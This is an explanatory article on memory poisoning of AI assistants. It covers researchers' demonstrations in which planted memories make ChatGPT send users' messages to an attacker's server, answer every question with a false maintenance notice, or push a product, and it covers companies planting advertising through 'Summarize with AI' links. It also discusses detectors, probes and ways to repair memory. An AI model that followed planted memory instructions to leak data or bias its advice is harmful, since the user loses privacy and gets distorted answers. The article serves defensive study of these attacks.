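Most publicly known uses of planted memories come from researchers' demonstrations. The main exception is advertising, which companies have tried to plant in the assistants of people who click their links. Researchers have also planted false personal facts. In one demonstration, Radware altered the medical history stored in ChatGPT, and the chatbot then gave harmful advice.

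### Sending conversations to an outsider

In September 2024 Rehberger published SpAIware, a demonstration in which a planted memory turned ChatGPT's macOS app into spyware. The attack worked because a web page or document could write to ChatGPT's memory, and the app would load an image from any web address the model put in a reply.

The second weakness lets data out because a web address can carry text. If the model follows an injected instruction to add the user's latest message to the address of a picture on the attacker's server, the app sends the message to that server when it loads the picture. The user doesn't have to click on anything. In Rehberger's video the picture was invisible, so the reply looked normal.

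This trick was older than ChatGPT's memory. According to the timeline on Embrace The Red, Rehberger reported it to OpenAI in April 2023, and that December OpenAI introduced a check on whether an address was safe to display. The check ran in the software on the user's device instead of on OpenAI's servers, so every version of ChatGPT needed its own. The web version had the check but the iPhone app didn't, and OpenAI released the macOS and Android apps in 2024 without it too.

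In Rehberger's demonstration, the user opened a hostile web page through ChatGPT, and ChatGPT saved an instruction from the page as a memory. The software then loaded that memory into every new conversation, and ChatGPT sent each message and reply to Rehberger's server. Without memory, an injected instruction like this could expose only the conversation in which the model read it.

Rehberger sent OpenAI the full spyware demonstration in June 2024. His injected text stopped working in July, but he found another version that did. In September OpenAI fixed the macOS app so that it no longer sent messages out through pictures. Web pages and documents could still write to memory, and Rehberger warned that the address check still let some information through.

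Others later found new ways to send data out. In 2025 Tenable used redirect links from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which OpenAI's check always accepted. Tenable planted a memory that the user wanted every response to include private information, in a form that sent it to the attacker.

By the time Radware ran its tests that autumn, OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web address if the address came from memory. The rule against using memory after Connectors still allowed ChatGPT to use memory first and Connectors second. Radware's hostile file therefore stored an instruction with no web address. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to check the user's inbox for an email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it. Another stored rule had ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user shared, so there was more to steal later.

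Storing a reference to an email would presumably also let the attacker change the assistant's orders by sending a new email, without planting a second memory. Rehberger had raised the possibility of such a command channel in 2024.

These thefts were all demonstrations, and so was the case in which a planted summary made a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock send out a booking. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, claims that data theft "had already occurred" before OpenAI's fix in December 2025. Radware's report describes only its researchers' tests and mentions no victims, so the entry is weak evidence of a real theft.

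A planted memory is worth the extra effort if an attacker wants information the user hasn't typed yet, but an attacker who only wants information the assistant already has may not need one. In *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Tenable describes how an injected instruction could make Gemini put the user's saved information into a web address and open it. Tenable reported this in April 2025, and Google fixed it in June.

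### Making the assistant refuse to work

Rehberger also used a planted memory to stop ChatGPT from answering questions. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a document made ChatGPT save a false memory that the user wanted every question answered with a notice that the service was under maintenance. ChatGPT then gave that notice in reply to every message, including in new chats. Rehberger called it the first memory attack he had seen that caused a persistent denial of service, the security term for making a system unavailable to its users.

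The stored sentence works as an order, even though it reads like a harmless preference, because ChatGPT loaded every memory into every conversation and the preference covered "all questions." In a product that retrieved only the memories relevant to a question, the same sentence might have had no effect most of the time.

ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" when it saved the sentence, and the user could restore the chatbot by finding and deleting the memory. But the planted notice plausibly explains the failure. Someone who believes that ChatGPT is under maintenance will probably wait or try again later, and has no reason to open the memory settings. Rehberger predicted that his readers would soon be cleaning up their parents' ChatGPT memories.

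This was also a demonstration, and it is unclear who would want to use it. A thief or an advertiser needs the assistant to keep working normally. Users notice a refusal at once, and the attacker gains nothing directly from it, so it would mainly suit someone who wanted to annoy users or embarrass the company.

### Advertising planted through links

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published evidence that businesses were trying to plant memories for promotion. They call the practice AI recommendation poisoning and compare it to adware and to the tricks websites use to rise in search results.

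Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts written to influence an assistant's memory (the introduction to their report has "over 50"). The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, marketing and recipe sites. All were real businesses, not criminal groups, and one sold security products.

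Most of the prompts that Microsoft reprints give the address of an article, ask for a summary, and tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, an authority on some subject, or a site to cite in future. The most aggressive ones put complete marketing copy into the assistant's memory, including product features and selling points. Another prompt names a web domain easily confused with a well-known site.

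Companies placed these prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages, and some of the links also arrived by email. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, including a free software package called CiteMET, which supplies the code for such buttons. The tools are marketed by their makers as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a website to rank higher in search results). Plugins add the buttons for site owners who don't write code. Visitors who click one have asked only for a summary, though the owner who installed it may think of it as a share button with some marketing attached.

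#### How the prompt gets in

The button is an ordinary link to the website of an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or Grok. These sites accept links with a prompt written into the address, so that people can share useful questions. When the user clicks, the site opens and puts the prompt into the message box. Tenable found in 2025 that ChatGPT also submitted such a prompt automatically, so a single click was enough to send it. If a site only fills in the box, the user can read the whole request before sending it.

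The instruction to remember the company therefore reaches the model as the user's own message, and the article need not contain any instructions. Unlike in the attacks through documents, the model doesn't mistake a stranger's words for its user's, because the assistant's website has already labelled them as the user's before the model reads them. The memory feature is meant to save what a user asks the model to save.

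The result is still a false memory, since the user never wrote or intended the request, but a defence that separates documents from user messages would not stop it. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false claims about users more often when the request came in a user's message than when it came in a document. However, the two tests used different samples, and neither involved links.

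Microsoft lists hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages as a separate way to plant memories. The promotional prompts it counted did not use that method, so they are not evidence that anyone outside research has planted a memory through a document.

#### What Microsoft counted

The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved a memory, or whether anyone bought something or trusted a source as a result. It shows a test with an invented website, after which the assistant's memory listed the site as a trusted source. But it reports that success varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had earlier reported in Copilot.

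As a count of companies, 31 is probably too low. The researchers drew it from links in email, and a button can sit on a website for months without anyone emailing its link. Anyone who wanted to know how many users had been affected would need different data, such as clicks and saved memories. (Microsoft gives its customers queries for finding the clicks.)

Microsoft's report opens with a story it labels hypothetical, about a chief financial officer who asks an assistant to compare cloud providers and commits millions to a contract on its recommendation, having forgotten a "Summarize with AI" button clicked weeks before. Microsoft also says the provider's name is fictitious. Two other accounts make the evidence look stronger than it is. Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* retells the story as though it had happened, and OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation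 Poisoning Attacks* (2026), another AI-generated entry, misreports the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies".

Microsoft's other examples of harm are also hypothetical, including a parent who gets a misleadingly reassuring answer about a game's safety. Many of the websites have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that has stored a site as authoritative might give more weight to what strangers post there. An honest company's advertising could then make the assistant easier for someone else to attack. Microsoft reports no test of this.

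### Can a planted bias change the advice?

The commercial attempts don't show whether a stored opinion changes a chatbot's answers. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenClaw in *MEMORY Wins All*, using opinions planted through social media comments. The comments contain no instructions and read like ordinary remarks for or against a topic, which could be political.

The instruction to save the comments comes from a skill, a package of directions that a user installs to teach OpenClaw a new task. This skill teaches it to summarise popular posts every day. The attacker publishes the skill and writes the comments with a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words. The skill tells the agent to save comments that have the pattern, each with a note on its topic, so that the agent recalls the comment when the user asks about that topic. The skill contains no opinion and the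 comments contain no instructions, so a filter that checks only one of them has little to flag. The skill passed all eight scanners that the researchers tried and the screening by ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills.

A judge model scored each later answer as +1 if it supported the topic, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it opposed it. The attack succeeded when the score matched the side the attacker had chosen. With six smaller models, it succeeded in at least 96 per cent of answers. With GPT-5.5, it succeeded in 91 per cent of answers in two of the four kinds of task, and the bias also carried over to the other two.

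The researchers ran all of these tests on a simulated social network with 7,000 comments they had made from public Reddit discussions. The attack also requires the user to install the attacker's skill, which is a bigger step than reading a document. The scores measure the assistant's answers, which may not change what a reader thinks.

An attacker who can get a skill installed has simpler options than planting memories, and some have used them. Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026. One, called money-radar, posed as a financial adviser for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It made the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any question, and told it always to use the links in the list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. OpenClaw deleted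 all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

Someone used the Money-radar skill to steer an assistant's advice for profit without planting a memory. Once installed, the skill had the same lasting influence as a planted memory because the agent read its directions each time the user asked about money. This case shows that the motive exists, but it also suggests that criminals might be slow to adopt planted memories, at least while installed skills are so easy to distribute and give attackers so much more control.

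### How serious is the danger?

In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia believes that organisations have time to prepare, because the people demonstrating the technique are mainly researchers. According to the article, attackers are not yet using it broadly. Neither IT Pro nor Microsoft names a person or company that has lost money through a planted memory.

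Kasabji nevertheless considers the technique a serious threat. He expects attackers to use poisoned memory as "a quiet form of persistence", keeping influence over a system without having to keep a malicious program running. Ordinary security tools may find no malware or stolen password. He sees the greatest risk in assistants that can act on what they remember, especially if they read material from outside the organisation. Rob O'Connor of the technology company Insight adds in the same article that a planted memory could affect purchasing or financial work long after everyone has forgotten the original conversation. Both work for companies that sell security or IT services, which gives them a reason to warn about new threats, though Kasabji's remark about having time to prepare plays down the urgency.

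In *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* (Homeland Security News Wire, September 2026), a researcher bases a similar warning on 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some of the attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Those that shifted the agent gradually or waited for a trigger could pass a test that examined one step at a time. An agent that behaves normally today may therefore still have a poisoned memory. The researchers generated the attacks themselves, so the total doesn't show how often real users are attacked.

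The best evidence on what people outside research are doing comes from searches of the web for injected instructions of every kind. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Many of the first hits were false alarms, such as research papers and blog posts that discuss prompt injection, so Google used Gemini and human reviewers to remove them. SecurityWeek reports that the remaining hits were a mixture of pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. A passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* describes most of the people who wrote the injected instructions as individuals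 who seemed to be running experiments or pranks.

That supports Kasabji's view that attackers have been slow to adopt what researchers publish. But the search covered public web pages and left out social media, and a web archive contains no private emails or shared files, the routes Radware used. The search also can't show whether an assistant read the text it finds and saved something. Any record of that would be in the user's own account.

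Researchers have continued to find new ways to plant memories. Clubic's *ChatGPT, Gemini et Claude peuvent se mélanger les pinceaux* describes work from July 2026, led by Yechao Zhang, in which a single email caused an agent that reads its user's inbox to save a false memory. The reply the user saw did not mention the change. The main target was OpenClaw, whose makers objected to the test's configuration. Their documentation recommends passing untrusted messages to a separate reader that has no memory tools. The objection is fair, but this setup protects only the users who adopt it.

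A real attack could also be hard to recognise, because assistants can form false memories without an attacker. Clubic reports that the journalist Andrew Grush ran an imaginary stock market simulation with ChatGPT, and six months later the chatbot was still citing it as real in conversations that had nothing to do with the stock market. If a stranger had planted those investments, Grush would have seen much the same answers. The small number of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an attack that leaves an obvious trace, such as a locked computer or an empty bank account.

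For now, the promotional links are the clearest sign that people outside research want to plant memories in other people's assistants. The companies behind them needed no special skill and mostly didn't try to hide who benefited, since an advertisement has to name the product. Someone planting a false account number would have more reason to hide it.

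## Why a false memory is hard to detect

A user or security team could catch a false memory in the document that carries it, as the assistant saves it, among the stored memories, or in a later answer. The evidence is different at each of these points, and most of it is weak.

### In the document

A web page's styling can hide text from anyone who views the page in a browser. Software that fetches a page for a language model often keeps the text and discards the styling, so the model can receive text that no visitor sees. The page about national parks that Unit 42 used against a travel assistant worked this way. A victim who opened the page first to check it would have seen what looked like a list of parks.

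A program therefore has to do the checking, but Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover attacks on memory. One likely reason is that these defences mostly target leaks and unauthorised actions, and saving a preference looks harmless by comparison.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested two kinds of detector on attacks against memory. The first is a document scanner, a separate language model that reads a document before the assistant does and tries to find and remove the planted passage. The best scanner, Google's open model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating the planted text, though this score is not a catch rate of 96 per cent. A developer would also need to know how often the scanner flags a passage in a clean document.

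The second kind of detector uses activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it reads the document. The researchers averaged these numbers over the text and trained small classifiers called probes to tell clean documents from documents with attack text.

The probes' performance was measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two poisoned documents score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The poisoned document scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean document, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

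The best single-layer probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 across six models, and as few as 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95. The signal was strongest in the middle and later layers, so the researchers suggest that the probes respond to how the model processes the request to save a memory, not only to telltale words.

Pulipaka and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of a text when it processes the rest. In every vulnerable model, attack texts that succeeded received more attention than those that failed. The averages were 0.8 and 0.5 on the researchers' scale for Gemma-4-26B, and 1.4 and 0.8 for Qwen-3.6-35B. But attention alone would be a poor way to detect false memories, because GPT-OSS-20B gave the attack text a noticeable amount of attention and still saved none of them in a limited test.

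### Moving a detector to another model

A probe is trained on one model's activations, and another model's activations are arranged differently. Even after the researchers aligned two models by the directions in which their activations vary most, a probe trained on one scored 0.48 to 0.54 on the other, about as good as guessing.

A second method, orthogonal Procrustes alignment, worked better. Let A and B be tables of the two models' activations for the same texts. The method finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises

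‖AQ − B‖

which is the overall distance between the two tables. Q leaves the distances between texts unchanged, so it turns one model's arrangement to face the same way as the other's without distorting it. With this alignment the transferred probes reached 0.74 to 0.85. At 0.80, a clean document would still outscore a poisoned one in a fifth of all pairs.

The drop from 0.99 overstates how much performance was lost in the transfer. In the same comparison, probes trained on the target model itself reached only 0.77 to 0.88, so moving a probe reduced performance only slightly once the researchers had aligned the models. If 125 documents are enough to train a good probe, a company could also train a new one whenever it changes models.

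A bigger obstacle is that only someone who runs a model can read its activations, so OpenAI could put a probe on ChatGPT, but its users and outside security companies could not. A scanner doesn't need this access, but it is also a language model reading hostile text, so an attacker can write text meant to manipulate both the scanner and the assistant.

### What the laboratory scores leave out

Both detectors look for text meant to make an assistant save something. But a document can contain a falsehood and no instructions, like the notice with the false account number in the tests by Fei and colleagues. The memory writer may still save the falsehood because it seems useful.

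Clean documents are also likely to be more varied than those in a test set. A company whose staff read articles about prompt injection would get the same kind of false alarms that Google did when it searched the web.

The largest omission is how rare attacks are. Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 is poisoned, and that a scanner catches 95 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. All three figures are assumptions. Out of 1,000,000 documents, 100 are poisoned and the scanner catches 95 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 clean documents, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are right is

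95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094

or about 1 in 100. In general, if b is the share of documents that are poisoned, c the share of those that the scanner catches and f the share of clean documents that it wrongly flags, an alarm is right with probability

cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are right, because almost all alarms come from clean documents. Even a scanner that caught all 100 attacks would be right in only about 1 alarm in 100. For half of the alarms to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 1 clean document in 10,500.

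A detector with a high AUROC can still have this problem. For example, a detector could score 1 per cent of clean documents above every poisoned one, and the rest below every poisoned one. Its AUROC would be 0.99, the top of the range that Pulipaka and colleagues reported, but any threshold low enough to catch even one poisoned document would also flag at least 1 per cent of the clean ones.

The result depends on the assumed share of poisoned documents. If an attacker targeted a company and 1 in 100 of its incoming documents were poisoned, about half of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. A second check can also help, because it only has to cover the roughly 10,000 documents that the first scanner flagged out of a million. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 47 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. But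 two language models may well make the same mistake, such as flagging a harmless blog post about prompt injection.

If an ordinary user gives her assistant ten documents a day, a scanner with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would interrupt her with a false alarm about every ten days. At the assumed share of attacks, she would meet a poisoned document about once in three years, and by then she would probably have learned to dismiss the warning. A scanner that removes suspect passages without warning her avoids the interruptions, but about 1 clean document in 100 would reach the assistant with some of its text missing.

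### In a link

A document scanner will not find a request to save a memory if the request is in a link, as it is with the promotional "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft has published sample searches for these links, which security teams can run on the records of Defender, its security software. The searches look for links to Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity or Grok in emails and Teams messages, extract the prompt from the address, and check it for words including "remember", "trusted", "authoritative", "future" and "cite".

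Searching links for keywords works on the promotional prompts because every one that Microsoft found contained a phrase such as "remember" or "in future conversations". An attacker who has read the keyword list can use other words or write the prompt in another language. The search will also match some innocent links, such as one a colleague might share with a prompt that asks an assistant to cite its sources.

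A third sample search looks for clicks on such links, if the customer's software records them. The sample searches cover a week, and customers can extend them to 30 days of raw data. A search in the autumn would therefore miss a click made in the spring, though the memory might still be there.

Microsoft suggests applying the same logic to browser history and web traffic logs, which would also cover buttons that people click while browsing. None of the searches can find instructions inside a document, because they examine only the link's address. A link with the prompt "summarise this page" raises no match, whatever the page contains. A match shows only that someone received or clicked a link, so the security team still has to check the user's stored memories to learn whether the assistant saved anything.

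### When the assistant saves it

The notices that ChatGPT and Gemini displayed in Rehberger's demonstrations give the user a chance to object while the document is still open. They can reveal a memory that came from a document, image or link, as long as the assistant's own memory tool saved it.

The timing of a notice can reveal more than its contents. A user who has just asked for a summary of an article has told the assistant nothing about herself, so a notice that it has saved a new memory should seem odd. The Einstein document weakened that clue by delaying the save until the user had sent another message. A notice would not seem odd in a long conversation about a holiday, where the user uploads a brochure but also mentions her budget and her children.

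Users also see the same notice for genuine memories. A planted preference for Pepsi looks as ordinary as a genuine one, and at the time of those tests, users had to click ChatGPT's notice to see the saved text.

A session summariser or memory manager can save an item after the user has left, without notifying her, as Unit 42's travel assistant did. A developer could send her a message afterwards, but she would already have closed the document it was about.

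Software that examines each memory as it arrives can also admit records that seem harmless but do damage later, as Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison*. (Wang and colleagues wrote a different paper with the same short title.) Some of these records take effect only after a trigger, and others do harm only when the assistant loads them together.

In an invented example of the second kind, an assistant has stored three false memories: the user's accountant is called Dana Reed, Reed uses a particular email address, and the user sends her accountant a copy of every invoice. If the assistant can send email, it may pass the user's invoices to a stranger. A check that examined the memories one at a time would have had no good reason to reject any of them, because each is an ordinary thing to remember. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes an attack of this type, MemCollusion. It also describes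 MemMorph, which disguises hostile records as technical facts to influence an agent's choice of tools.

### In the store

Pulipaka and colleagues planted a false memory saying that the user has type 2 diabetes. If a user who does have the disease tells her assistant about it, the assistant may save the same sentence. A program that reads only the sentence must judge both memories the same way, so it either misses the false one or rejects the true one. It could do better with provenance, a record of where each memory came from and whether the user confirmed it, but a store that holds only text lacks this record.

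A user can recognize false personal facts that the program can't, because she knows, for example, whether she has diabetes. Reviewing saved memories is therefore the best check on such facts, and it works however the memory was saved. Microsoft advises users to review their memories and look for entries they don't remember creating.

That test can mislead, because assistants save and infer things without being asked. A user may not recognise a true note about her taste in novels that the assistant inferred from several chats. She may also accept a false one that sounds like something she might have said. Few people could be sure that they never called a certain website a good source on cryptocurrency. For notes about the outside world, such as the download address of a software package, she may have no better information than the assistant.

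A false memory such as "The user is 102" is easy to spot in a list of short items, but much harder to spot as half a sentence in a page of summary. Users also have to go and look for it. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, they have to go through six menu entries to reach the saved memories, which are only one of the three kinds of memory that Copilot keeps. Microsoft concedes that people who suspected a planted memory wouldn't know how to check.

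Later conversations can make a false memory look better supported. Yang and colleagues describe the store after session t as

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where Mₜ₋₁ is the store as the previous session left it, τₜ is the record of the latest session and U is whatever the memory system does to combine them. The assistant reads from Mₜ₋₁ before session t begins, so an old false memory can influence the very session that produces the next notes. Suppose an assistant recommends Brand X for a party because of a planted preference, and the user buys it. The system may then save the true fact that she served Brand X at her daughter's birthday. That note comes from a session with no hostile document in it, and anyone who checks the original preference will find it confirmed.

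### In a later answer

An answer shaped by a false memory can look like ordinary personalisation, such as a dinner plan with little sugar or a shopping list that names a brand of cola. Even if the user becomes suspicious, the document that planted the memory may be weeks old. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references, which could help if the reply mentions a preference the user knows she doesn't have. But the explanation is also generated text, and it may give plausible reasons for choosing a product without mentioning the memory. Microsoft reports no test of this method.

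*DriftGuard* proposes estimating how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour, which is a more direct measurement than looking for suspicious wording. A simple version of this would run the same request with and without a memory and compare the results. If an agent uploads a report to an unknown server only when a certain note is loaded, that note is worth checking. This test can identify the responsible memory even when its wording is bland, but it cannot show that the memory is false, because a real diabetes diagnosis changes a dinner plan as much as an invented one.

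Some thefts leave a pattern in the order of the agent's actions. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that had to call a memory tool to learn where to send stolen information. In a successful attack, the agent recalled a fact from memory and then sent an email, which rarely happened in sessions without theft. Rewording the planted memory does not remove this pattern, because the agent still has to look up the address before it can send the email.

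The method works only where the software records each recall as a separate call. In Rehberger's tests, ChatGPT loaded every saved memory at the start of a conversation, so no such call would appear. Honest users may also produce the pattern in some products, for example by asking an assistant to email the dentist whose address it has saved. A false preference or diagnosis doesn't make the assistant send anything, so it doesn't produce the pattern.

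#### Checking one step at a time

The 2,614 simulated attacks described in Homeland Security News Wire come from a study by Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina. Each attack took several steps, and the researchers tracked the agent's behavior over time. The study appeared in the journal IEEE Access, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026).

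The researchers divided the attacks into chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Checks of single steps could miss the last two. In slow drift, each step differs only slightly from the one before, so a check that compares neighbouring steps may also miss the change.

In some attack sequences, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before the attack took effect, the Regina researcher explains in an article republished by Stuff, a South African technology site. A security team that saw the behaviour become less worrying might wrongly conclude that the attack had failed. The researcher recommends judging the whole sequence, from the first suspicious text to the agent's later actions. The article does not state what share of the attacks went undetected, or how often a check of whole sequences would wrongly flag an agent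 that was behaving normally.

The advice is easier to follow in a laboratory than in a product. A tester can run twenty simulated sessions in an afternoon and knows when the attack began. A company watching real users would have to store weeks or months of their conversations and compare them, and many users would object to that on privacy grounds.

#### Activity logs

Amazon Bedrock offers developers logs of every prompt and response, and a feature called Trace that shows an agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and use of memory. In Unit 42's demonstration, complete logs would have contained the hidden passage in the summariser's input and the invented "validation goal" in its output. They would also have shown the agent, days later, planning the extra step and opening the attacker's web address.

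Logs can therefore record the document, the memory write and the later answer, even when a background summariser makes the write without displaying a notice. They are most useful when an investigator already has a lead, such as a strange web request, that she can trace back to the session that caused it. Without such a lead, she would have to search for one false sentence among thousands of true ones. In the Brand X case, the logs would show that the assistant read an article, saved a preference and later used it, but she would have to ask the user whether the preference was real.

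## Why a false memory is hard to undo

A false memory is easiest to undo when it is a single item on a short list. When a planted sentence made ChatGPT answer every question with a maintenance notice, the user could open the memory settings, find the sentence and delete it. OpenAI says ChatGPT does not use a deleted saved memory to personalise later answers, but the company may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

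That repair works because the user can see the item, knows that it is false and has only one copy to delete. If she can't tell which item is false, she may delete a true one or leave everything as it is. Even if she finds the false one, its content may remain elsewhere.

### What deletion does in current products

A user who becomes suspicious of a document might delete the chat in which she opened it, but in ChatGPT this can leave the saved memory in place. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) said that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", and the current help page still says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Deleting only the memory leaves the chat, which ChatGPT can also draw on. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* therefore advises users to delete both the memory and the chat where they originally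 shared the information.

The user never shared the information in a planted memory, so she has to find the chat in which ChatGPT read the attacker's document. A search for "Brand X" may not find it if the visible messages are only about garden parties. The memory's date could narrow the search, but Rehberger reported on Embrace The Red that in 2024 ChatGPT loaded each memory with a date other than the day it was saved, and that he could not work out what the date meant.

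ChatGPT's newer memory gives users more places to check for a false claim. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations at once. Users can review this memory on a summary page, but the page shows only the highlights. A user can delete a false sentence there without knowing whether the same claim has influenced something the page leaves out. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a piece of information completely to check the summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in the Library and connected apps.

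Some of the controls do less than a user might expect. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but does not delete its source. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows but not past chats. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats.

A list called Sources, which can appear below a personalised answer, may help. It can show which past chat, saved memory, file or email contributed to the answer, and sometimes the user can delete the chat or memory from there. If a shopping list includes Brand X, the user could use Sources to trace it back to the chat about garden parties. OpenAI cautions that Sources may not show every factor behind an answer.

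Microsoft 365 Copilot users can delete individual saved memories or turn memory off, and Microsoft suggests considering a full reset after clicking a questionable link. Claude and Gemini also let users edit or delete stored memories. In all three products, it is sensible to check the memories again after deleting a suspicious chat, and once more a few days later.

### How a deleted memory can return

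After a user deletes a false memory, the document that planted it may still be in her files or inbox. If the same model reads the document again, the attack has much the same chance of success as before. If the document is shared, a colleague's assistant could also read it and store the false memory. Disconnecting Gmail or another app stops ChatGPT from reading it in future, but doesn't delete earlier conversations that used its content.

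An assistant may also keep the old version of a memory in its store after being told that the memory is wrong. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems that developers can add to agents. They gave each system an old company policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release.

When the systems had to work out from ordinary text that the old policy no longer applied, cognee, langmem and Mem0 stored both policies and did not mark the old one as revoked in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti marked it in four and Zep in six. A user who writes "I don't actually like Brand X" could likewise end up with two contradictory memories.

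Marking the old policy as invalid did not always keep it out of later answers either. In another test, where the mark was definitely present, Graphiti still returned the old policy every time, as did Mem0 with its default filter switched off. Both ranked it above the replacement. Agents running on nine models then took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1 per cent. Telling the models to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2 per cent, because the text they received did not show which policy was outdated. A filter that removed revoked records before the model read them lowered the rate to zero.

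The policies in this study were genuine but outdated, and no attacker had planted them. The same failure would affect a false memory that a system marked as invalid instead of deleting.

### Copying a planted topic forward

A false memory in Amazon Bedrock could outlast the session summary that first recorded it. The summary containing the "validation goal" that Unit 42 planted would expire after 30 days by default, or 365 at most. But the template for each new summary has a field for earlier summaries, so the summariser could copy the planted topic into a new summary with its own retention period.

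By default, a summary from day 0 would expire on day 30. If the user returned on day 25 and the summariser copied the topic, the copy would last until day 55. Another visit on day 50 could produce a second copy that lasted until day 80. A developer who deleted only the first summary would leave the copies in place.

This is an inference from the template. Unit 42 did not test it, and parts of the template make it less likely. The template's instructions are to summarise the current conversation, with earlier summaries supplied only as context, and to leave out any topic nobody mentioned.

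The attack seems more likely to persist by another route, though Unit 42 did not test this one either. The template also requires every detail of the assistant's actions, including the parameters it used. In the later session, the travel assistant had opened the attacker's web address with the user's booking details in it. A complete and accurate summary would therefore record the address as part of how the assistant made a booking. The next session's model could then repeat this step as normal procedure, even without the original topic.

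*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes work on "Zombie Agents", in which later memory updates can renew an injected instruction and keep the unauthorised behaviour going across sessions.

### Deletion, an earlier snapshot or a full reset

Suppose an assistant has 200 notes about a user. Ten weeks ago, it read a hostile article and saved a false note. It has saved 30 notes since then, including the false one, and two of the others are based on it. These numbers are invented to illustrate what each kind of repair would lose.

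Deleting the false note leaves everything else in place, including the two notes based on it. Restoring a snapshot from just before the assistant read the article removes all three without anyone having to trace them, but it also discards the 27 true notes saved in the ten weeks since. Only a full reset works if the user knows neither which note is false nor when the assistant saved it, but it discards all 197 true notes.

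The snapshot must also predate the attack. If the user wrongly thinks she read the article a month ago and restores a snapshot from five weeks ago, she loses 15 notes and keeps the false one. OpenAI lists version history among the controls for saved memories on some plans and platforms, which could allow this kind of repair. But neither restoring a snapshot nor resetting the stored memories would be enough if the assistant also learns from past chats and the chat with the hostile document is still there.

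### When an attacker deletes true memories

Injected instructions in a hostile document can also delete a user's true memories, as they did in both Rehberger's and Radware's tests of ChatGPT. Rehberger recommended on his blog, Embrace The Red, that ChatGPT always ask for confirmation before deleting all memories.

A missing memory can be harder to notice than a false one. A user who reads her list of memories may spot a false preference, but she will only notice that her nut allergy is missing if she remembers that it was listed. The "Memory updated" notice also appears for deletions, which gives her a chance to check. If she misses the notice, the assistant may suggest a recipe with almonds.

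To repair the damage, she would have to tell ChatGPT the facts again, unless her account has a usable version history or ChatGPT relearns them from old chats. Deleting every chat after an attack is therefore risky, because the chats that contain the hostile document may also hold the only remaining record of what the user told the assistant. OpenAI keeps logs of deleted memories for safety and debugging, but its help page describes no way for users to restore memories from them.

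### Tests of repair

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that designed MemPoison, compared several ways to repair an agent after a bad memory has already affected an answer in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. They built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The main fault was a poisoned memory in 42 cases, and the rest involved outdated memories, another user's memories or corrupted summaries. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the repair methods started with the faulty memories already identified.

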